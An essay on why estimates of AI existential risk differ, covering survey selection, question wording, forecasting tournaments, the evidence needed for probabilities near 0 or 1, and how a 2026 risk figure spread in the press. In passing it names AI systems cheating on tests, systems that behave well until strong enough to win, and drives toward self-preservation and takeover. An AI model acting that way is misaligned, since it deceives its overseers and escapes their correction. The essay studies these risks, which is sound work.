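*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons behind such figures. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and asked the 111 who took part to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI, not to estimate probabilities.

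| Panel | Response rate | Event | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | About 15% | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% | 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on wording |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | The same | 10% | 18.3% | Middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Recruited panel | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – | Highest answer 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out zeros |
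| AI experts in the same tournament | Recruited panel | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – | Mostly from 0.1% to near-certainty |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | Middle half from 14% to 50% |
| Field's experts, 2025 | About 10% | None; agreement with statements | – | – | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated |

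### Who is asked and who answers

People who think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone rarely make a career of preventing it, so a poll of people in that career will give a high figure. The summit's organisers acknowledge this. One critic went further, complaining that the organisers invite people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, give them memos by its central figures to read, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree. The survey's author replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos. That may be right, but it doesn't address the complaint about how attendees were chosen.

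Interviews are also subject to selection bias. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the non-profit Palisade Research published videos in 2026 of twelve people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade says it approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The videos show that some insiders are very worried, but not what share of insiders are.

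To avoid hand-picking respondents, AI Impacts invites people who published at certain venues, whatever they think about risk. But nine out of ten of those it invited in 2024 didn't reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano gave an example of how this could skew the results. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among everyone invited would be only about 20%. The same correction to the 2024 survey, where 51% gave at least 10%, would lower the share to about 26% and the median to below 10%.

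The factor of three is hypothetical, and the bias could run the other way. Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias by comparing how different groups of researchers responded. This can reveal, for example, that junior researchers reply more often than senior ones, but nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think about extinction. AI Impacts also believes that its 2024 sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. It isn't obvious which way their absence moves the result, because these researchers see new capabilities first but also have careers and shares that depend on AI going well.

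Selecting respondents also means deciding who counts as an expert. Field found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain resources, and it is central to most arguments for a high p(doom). Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

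The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship, so they are a poor guide to what a typical well-read expert would conclude. On this evidence, I would not dismiss AI researchers' low estimates as mere ignorance, but publishing on machine learning does not make someone an expert on whether people can control AI.

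### How the wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey accidentally tested how wording affects answers. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about the same outcomes from AI in general gave 5%. The mean was also higher for the question about control. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. People could also use AI to destroy each other. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that the more pessimistic researchers all got the question about control. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

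Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the organisers instead asked some of them about the full automation of labour, a logically similar milestone, the answer was 122 years. The gap remained in the 2024 survey, where the two dates were 2042 and 2098.

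Critics also object to raising extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the 2023 questions favours alarm. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described in Portfolio, offers some support for this. When asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. But the two results are compatible, because an open question measures what people are thinking about rather than how likely they think a particular event is. A person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about something she expects to happen next year.

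Some surveys have asked people to divide 100% between five outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and 5% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which used similar wording. Neither figure is strictly an estimate of extinction risk, because extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million also has to enter 0.0001% and make the other four numbers add up to 99.9999%, so she may well round to 0% or 1%.

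The tournament's organisers tested how much the question's format can affect answers from members of the public. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million, 1.5 million times lower. The experiment can't separate the effect of using odds from that of giving examples, because it changed both at once. Being asked for a percentage makes 1% feel like about the smallest sensible answer, while a list of very rare events may lead people to answer too low. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the format might affect their answers less. But AI Impacts also asks them for percentages, so some who answer 1% may think the probability is much lower.

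What people read just before a question could also affect their answers. Field tested this by randomly giving his respondents one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

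Organisers can also change the meaning of an answer when they report it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually say each description fitted best. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the institute then reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it has since corrected the wording.

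### Medians, means and round numbers

In each of these surveys that has both figures, the mean is well above the median because a few people give very high answers and nobody can answer below zero. Nine of the 59 summit attendees put the risk at 70% or more. Their answers add at least 10.7 percentage points to the 34% mean, but the median would be the same if they had all said 30%. Reporters sometimes confuse the two averages. For example, IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% medians of the 2023 survey "mean" predictions.

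The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is closer to what a policymaker should believe if she thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because a 40% chance of a 50% risk still contributes 20 percentage points to the overall risk. But disagreement among low estimates barely affects the mean. If everyone who answered 1% had answered one in a billion instead, the mean would fall by less than a percentage point, even though those estimates would be ten million times smaller.

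People also tend to answer in round numbers, as the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% suggest, so a small shift in answers can make the median jump. On the general question, the median doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the 2024 survey, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, already gave at least 10%, and in 2024 the share across all the wordings was 51%. If few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, the median doubles as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half.

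Round numbers also spread from one source to another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Kauk warns that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect published expert polls in the training data. The tournament's figures aren't entirely independent of earlier surveys either, because its organisers gave participants earlier expert estimates as background, where these existed.

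### What months of paid argument did

The tournament tested whether people would agree if they had the time and a reason to listen. Participants read background material, wrote out their reasoning and debated in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored until then, they also used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. To do well, sceptics and worried experts had to understand what the other group believed.

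It made very little difference. The organisers found hardly any convergence within teams, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active. These were the medians for extinction caused by AI:

| Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | About 36 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | About 8 |

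The groups differ most, in relative terms, on the nearest date. Disagreement within each group is even larger, so "experts think 3%" leaves out most of what the tournament found. Press reports sometimes leave out the difference between the groups too. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent" without mentioning that the superforecasters' figure was eight times lower.

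The Forecasting Research Institute checked the accuracy of the participants' short-term forecasts and found that, among the experts, it had no meaningful relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. The worried and the sceptical had made very similar predictions about the next few years, as had the experts and the superforecasters, so the results couldn't favour either side. Among members of the public, those with more accurate short-term forecasts tended to give lower risks, but that may only be because people who answer carelessly give high numbers to everything.

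The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have also brought forward their date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and then to 2042.

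Slow expected progress in AI explains only part of why the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are so low. They gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that human-level AI exists. If all of their 0.03% risk for 2050 came from worlds where that happens, their risk given human-level AI would be roughly 0.03% divided by 0.2, or 0.15%. A superforecaster who became certain that such AI would arrive by 2050 would therefore still be well below the experts' 1.1%, unless she also changed her mind about how dangerous it is. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the remaining gap is about sevenfold.

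### Forecasts of smaller disasters

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, so some panels ask about disasters that are smaller, sooner and easier to observe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. According to IDM, after three rounds in late 2025 the panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

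The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked about events less severe than extinction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes one such question, from late spring 2026, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers political harm. Experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

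These forecasts set an upper limit on p(doom). AI-caused extinction by 2030 would kill more than a million people, so a consistent forecaster can't think it more likely than an AI disaster that kills at least a million people by 2030. The Delphi figures don't provide a useful limit because an expert who said 10% may have been thinking of financial losses. Forecasts of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity provide a much tighter limit. Turning that limit into an estimate requires knowing how often a disaster of that size would go on to kill everyone, and there is no data on that.

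The occurrence or absence of smaller disasters could also be evidence about extinction risk, but the strength of that evidence depends on one's theory of the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is heading for an AI takeover, and expects failures to grow gradually, as Joseph Carlsmith thinks they might. This person therefore gives an 80% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 if the world is heading for a takeover, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If 2035 arrives without such a disaster, the 10% estimate should fall to about 2.7% (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8)).

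His sister also starts at 10%, but she expects dangerous systems to behave well until they are strong enough to win. She thinks a major disaster by 2035 is 20% likely whether or not AI eventually causes extinction, so a quiet decade would reassure him but leave her at 10%. Forecasts of smaller disasters can still show who predicts AI-related events well, which is more relevant than predicting elections well, but they can't show which of the two has the right theory.

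## What it takes to justify a probability near 0 or 1

Some individuals give figures far more extreme than the average panel estimates for this century. Published versions of Roman Yampolskiy's figure range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The highest appears in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which also lists Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%. If both men mean the same event, one of them considers the eventual outcome almost impossible.

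An extreme credence can be reasonable. People are rightly more than 99.9% sure of many things, including that a particular lottery ticket will lose. But such a credence requires a lot of evidence, and anyone who bases it on an argument has to be almost sure that the argument contains no mistake.

### Evidence measured in odds

Evidence multiplies the odds a person gives a claim by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely gives it odds of 1 to 9. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, she needs evidence that is 171 times more likely if extinction is coming than if it isn't, because 171 ÷ 9 = 19. To reach 99.9%, or 999 to 1, she needs evidence that is 8,991 times more likely.

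Evidence is often easier to count in *bits*, where one bit doubles the odds. If a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, each flip that lands heads supplies one bit of evidence that it is two-headed, because a two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads as a fair one. Someone who starts 10% sure that the coin is two-headed needs eight heads in a row to become more than 95% sure, and fourteen to become more than 99.9% sure.

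The table shows how much evidence it takes to reach other figures from 10%. For figures below 10%, the evidence has to favour survival.

| Credence in doom | Odds | Multiplier needed, starting from 10% | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.999999% | About 100 million to 1 | About 900 million | 29.7 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 8,991 | 13.1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 171 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 11 | 3.5 |
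| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1,111 | 10.1 |

Yampolskiy's lowest and highest figures, 99.9% and 99.999999%, look almost the same as percentages. But getting from the first to the second takes another 16.6 bits of evidence, which is more than it takes to get from 10% to 99.9%. A higher starting point helps only somewhat, since someone who begins at 50% still needs 10 bits to reach 99.9%.

A single observation about AI rarely provides enough evidence to justify a probability near 0 or 1. For example, AI systems sometimes cheat on tests. If this is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, observing it raises a 10% probability of extinction to about 18%. A second example of the same behaviour less than doubles the odds again, because the first made it less surprising. Similarly, ten essays making the same argument aren't ten separate pieces of evidence.

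### The chance that the argument is wrong

A good enough argument could supply all of the evidence at once. If somebody proved that nobody can control a superintelligence and that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, anyone who had checked the proof could be almost certain that building one would cause human extinction. Yampolskiy makes this kind of argument in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. When Fridman asks him how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation in the next hundred years, Yampolskiy answers that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

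However, an argument can look sound and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. An expert who calculates a risk has estimated only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues wrote about very small probabilities but note that very large ones have the same problem.

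Suppose an argument makes doom 99.9% likely if it is sound. A reader who is 90% sure that it is sound, and would otherwise put doom at 20%, should have a credence in doom of 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 92%. If the argument made doom 99.999999% likely instead, her credence should still be about 92%, because nearly all of her doubt is about whether the argument is sound.

To reach 99.9%, she would have to put the chance of a mistake in the argument at no more than about 1 in 800, even if doom would be certain were the argument correct. To reach 99.999999%, she would have to put it at no more than about 1 in 80 million. A pessimist might raise the 20% to 80%, since the world could be in great danger even if this argument fails, but that only brings the overall estimate up to about 98%.

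The formula is an equally serious problem for LeCun's figure. If an argument makes doom 0.01% likely, the same 90% trust and 20% fallback give an answer of about 2%, which is two hundred times his upper limit. With a much lower fallback of 1%, which he could argue for, the answer is about 0.11%, still eleven times his limit.

Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that extra uncertainty could move a probability either way. They agree that this is true in general, but near 0 or 1 there is little room to move except towards the middle. If an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any other estimate will be higher.

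Serious mistakes in scientific arguments aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, in which physicists used an argument with around 30 steps to put the chance of destroying the Earth below about two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the physicists' upper limit for the risk.

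The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the accelerator had been running for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they got an even smaller risk, below one in a trillion per year. The mistake hadn't hidden a danger, but the experts who relied on the argument couldn't have known that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the risk from physics experiments. That is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1, and no human argument is reliable enough by itself to justify a probability that small.

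A mistake can be in the calculation, in the model, or in the theory behind the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out an important reaction. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Arguments about superintelligence involve little calculation, so their mistakes are more likely to be in the theory, as Kelvin's was. There may be an undiscovered fact about how trained systems acquire their aims, and it could make the risk higher or lower than people expect.

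The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings used three to show that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would be harmless. They argued that the black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that would make their effects visible elsewhere in the universe, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If the reader from the earlier example had two independent arguments for doom, each 90% likely to be sound, her answer would rise from 92% to about 99.1%. With three, it would be about 99.8%. But most arguments for near-certain doom share the premise that training doesn't control what an AI system ends up aiming at, so they could all fail together.

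Confidence that superintelligence can't be controlled is not enough to justify Yampolskiy's figure, because humanity could also survive if technical barriers prevent superintelligence, governments ban it, its goals don't lead it to destroy us, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these has a 10% chance of happening when the ones before it have failed, doom is about 66% likely. If each has a 1% chance, doom is about 96% likely. A 99.9% probability of doom requires an average chance of about 1 in 4,000, and 99.999999% requires about 1 in 400 million. It is hard to see what evidence could show that a ban on building superintelligence has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding, let alone 1 in 400 million.

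### How often people are right when they are certain

In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how often people are right when they feel virtually certain. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and stated the odds that their answers were correct. They were right about 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and about 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1. They were confident enough in these odds to bet money on them.

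The political scientist Philip Tetlock found something similar among professionals. His project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts rated how likely each of three outcomes of a political or economic event was on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they rated whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* says he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), many of the experts explained away even their worst misses as near misses.

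These studies are a good reason to distrust feelings of certainty, but they weren't designed to test figures like LeCun's. An expert who thinks an outcome is 2% likely will probably answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, so Tetlock's 15% includes answers from many people who would never have said 0.01%. Psychologists also disagree about how much of the overconfidence in trivia experiments comes from tricky questions. People tend to be most overconfident about hard questions and can be underconfident about easy ones. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players show little or no overconfidence, but they find out quickly and often whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about extinction.

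In the later paper *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts in Tetlock's earlier work had done. The main study covered forecasts of one to five years, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts are futile. The researchers also scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where change was slow but not too rare, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The arrival of superintelligence would be much less like anything in the forecasters' experience than those topics were.

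It is also unclear how to apply these error rates to a particular claim. Treating Yampolskiy's claim as a typical sure thing gives doom about a 73% chance, while treating LeCun's as a typical claim of impossibility gives it about a 15% chance. The study therefore gives incompatible answers depending on whose claim one starts with. It suggests that both men are probably too confident, but it can't show which is closer to the truth.

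### What overstatement costs

The logarithmic score shows why a forecaster who is right nine times out of ten should say 90% rather than 99.9%. Written as a loss, the score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so smaller is better. If she said 90% and the event happened, she loses 0.11. If it didn't happen, she loses 2.30, because she had given that outcome only 10%. She can expect the smallest loss by stating the probability she believes.

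If 90% of a group of claims come true, a forecaster who gives each claim a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. A forecaster who says 99.9% loses almost nothing when she is right but 6.91 when she is wrong, so her average loss is about 0.69, the same as if she had said 50% every time. At 99.999999%, her average loss would be 1.84, and at 100% it would be infinite.

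Excessive caution also increases the average loss. For claims that come true 99.9% of the time, saying 90% gives an average loss of about 0.11, compared with less than 0.01 for saying 99.9%. The penalty for overstatement is much larger. Of these two answers, 99.9% gives the lower average loss only for claims that come true more than about 98% of the time.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

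Kay points out in *Spotting a banking crisis is not like predicting the weather* that a 10% chance of rain is consistent with both rain and no rain, which is why checking calibration takes many forecasts. Harford notes that when the prediction is that everyone will die, even setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory test.

If AI kills everyone, LeCun's loss under the logarithmic score will be at least 9.2, but nobody will be left to calculate it or credit Yampolskiy. If humanity survives the next hundred years, people will be able to calculate Yampolskiy's loss as 6.9 for his lowest figure and 18.4 for his highest. The score therefore stops rewarding honesty. A forecaster who cared only about her record would give extinction a probability of zero, whatever she believed, because nobody could score that forecast if it were wrong. A forecaster who wants attention now can give a high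 probability and a distant deadline, and will probably be dead before the forecast can be scored.

Survival to date is weak evidence against most forecasts of doom. If the yearly risk of extinction were a constant 6.7%, the risk over a century would be 99.9%, but there would still be about a 50% chance of surviving the first ten years. Someone who began the decade with equal credence in that theory and in no risk at all should end it with about one-third credence in the theory. Survival is even weaker evidence against a theory that the danger starts only when somebody builds superintelligence, because the years before that would be safe even if the theory were true. The passage of time alone can't disprove a forecast with no deadline, such as the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

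Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived so far will find that it has, however dangerous the past was. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about the accelerator. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence that the risk is low.

Forecasts of smaller disasters avoid these problems, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory of a rare disaster correctly predicts more common ones. Harford describes a new project of this kind, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. An upper limit of 5% on the risk of extinction by 2050 is consistent with LeCun's figure, but also with a figure hundreds of times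 higher.

### When certainty is reasonable

Some extreme probabilities are easy to justify. Ord and colleagues accept Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million. A lottery organiser can do so because they know exactly how the draw works and have seen many draws. People can also justify tiny probabilities without counting cases. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, although nobody can rule it out completely, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

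Unlike with the pencil, many researchers have described ways for AI to cause extinction that other researchers find plausible. To justify a probability near 0, LeCun has to explain why each of them is almost certain to fail. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg recalls Arthur C. Clarke's warning about a "failure of nerve", in which experts refuse to follow a trend to its conclusion and so become too confident that something is impossible.

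LeCun's comparisons are also hard to turn into a number. According to Axios, he says that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Someone who gives a nuclear holocaust a 5% chance could agree and still think doom is 0.5% likely. His other comparison, that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, implies a far lower probability. Ord and colleagues put the probability of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, or one in ten million over a century, which is a thousandth of 0.01%. LeCun may have meant only that the risk is too small to worry about.

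A patent examiner can be nearly certain that the next perpetual motion machine won't work, because it would break a law of physics that people have tested for generations. Yampolskiy argues for a high extinction probability by comparing controlling AI to building such a machine, but the comparison doesn't justify the same confidence because no equally well-tested law rules out controlling AI.

His argument is stronger as a claim about accumulating risk. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if the chance of nuclear war is an independent 1% each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. People often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. If superintelligent systems carried a fixed risk of catastrophe every year, and humanity kept running them forever, catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. But the yearly risk might soon fall close to zero, perhaps because the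 systems help to make themselves safer. Someone who gives that a 10% chance can't put the probability of catastrophe far above 90%, however many years she considers.

Averaging such different figures treats the two people as equally likely to be right, whatever their reasons. The result also depends on the scale. The ordinary average of 99.9% and 0.01% is about 50%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product) gives about 24%. If Yampolskiy's highest figure replaces his lowest, the ordinary average is still about 50%, but the odds method gives 99%. A speaker can therefore greatly raise an average of odds just by adding more nines. An estimate of 50% also needs justification, since moving there from 10% takes evidence that is nine times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't.

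### Karnofsky's bounds and ranges of probability

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was considering a scenario in which AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives very soon and the world is otherwise much like today's.

Karnofsky's main reason is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. In *Success without dignity*, he argues that it could plausibly be trivial or extremely difficult. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the alignment field hardly grows. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that if AI develops fairly gradually, there is a good chance that "we just get lucky and we're fine". Later, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make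 AI safer*, when he was working at Anthropic, he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if people remain reckless.

These bounds apply only if powerful AI arrives, so someone who thinks it won't arrive in the next decade can still give a low figure for that period. But the bounds are very hard to reconcile with LeCun's figure. If takeover is at least 10% likely once such AI exists, and takeover counts as doom, then an overall risk below 0.01% means the chance of anyone ever building it is below 1 in 1,000. Yampolskiy's figure is above the upper bound, whether or not he assumed that somebody builds superintelligence.

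Karnofsky's numbers reflect his judgement about how much anyone could know, and the exact cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A reader who was 97% sure that a strong argument for doom was right, and who would put the probability of doom at 20% if it was wrong, would arrive at about 97%. That is a bold claim, but human reasoning is sometimes that reliable. The case against claiming 99.999999% is much stronger than the case against claiming 95%.

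Some philosophers think a person with this little evidence should represent their belief with a range or set of probabilities, called *imprecise probabilities*, rather than a single number. Jan Leike's answer of more than 10% and less than 90% is easy to read as such a range. Given new evidence, the person updates every probability in the range. Evidence nine times likelier if doom is coming than if it isn't would move Leike's range to between 50% and about 99%.

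A range shows how little someone knows, which a single number can hide. Two people may both say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, one because she knows it is fair and the other because he has no idea how it is weighted. After three heads in a row, she will still say 50%, but he should say 80% if he began by treating every possible weighting as equally likely. Supporters of single numbers reply that he can express his ignorance by spreading his credence over the possible weightings and still give 50% for the first toss.

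Using a range also creates problems. A person whose range is 0.01% to 20% may find that a costly precaution is justified at 20% but not at 0.01%, so she needs another rule to decide. If she widens the range to cover everything from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence will never narrow it, because learning more can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If she uses a narrower range, she has to justify its ends. LeCun could fairly ask someone who says 10% to 90% why she has ruled out 5%.

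## How figures rise and harden in public debate

People who publish a range or a lower bound can't control how others repeat it. In September 2026 an AI researcher posted the figure ">10%" on X, and tens of millions of people saw it. Within three days, journalists had credited it to the wrong man and moved its deadline about six years earlier.

### September 2026, day by day

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In his most quoted sentence, which contains no probability, he wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

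Evan Hubinger replied soon afterwards that Coxon was right about what people at the companies believe. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a follow-up post, he said that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* printed the two posts side by side.

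Some of Wednesday's coverage was careful. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the lower bound, who gave it and the period it covered. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that Hubinger was giving his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that current models pose no risk of extinction, which TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarised as no need to worry "yet". Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the same day. He gave no number this time, but according to Axios he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

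By Thursday Coxon's post, which gave no probability, had over 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hubinger's post, which did give one, had 37.2 million in the copy reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, thought Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believe but had no expertise in how a machine might wipe out a species. He also argued that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the companies richer and more powerful.

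The count passed 150 million on Friday. The same day, TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) promised readers "just how much time we have left". The article is compatible with what TMZ had published two days earlier, because Coxon was talking about future systems both times, but someone who read only the two summaries would think he had become much more alarmed.

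The following week, people complained about the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), an engineer, argued that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Gold was happy for insiders to warn the public, as long as they didn't make up a probability.

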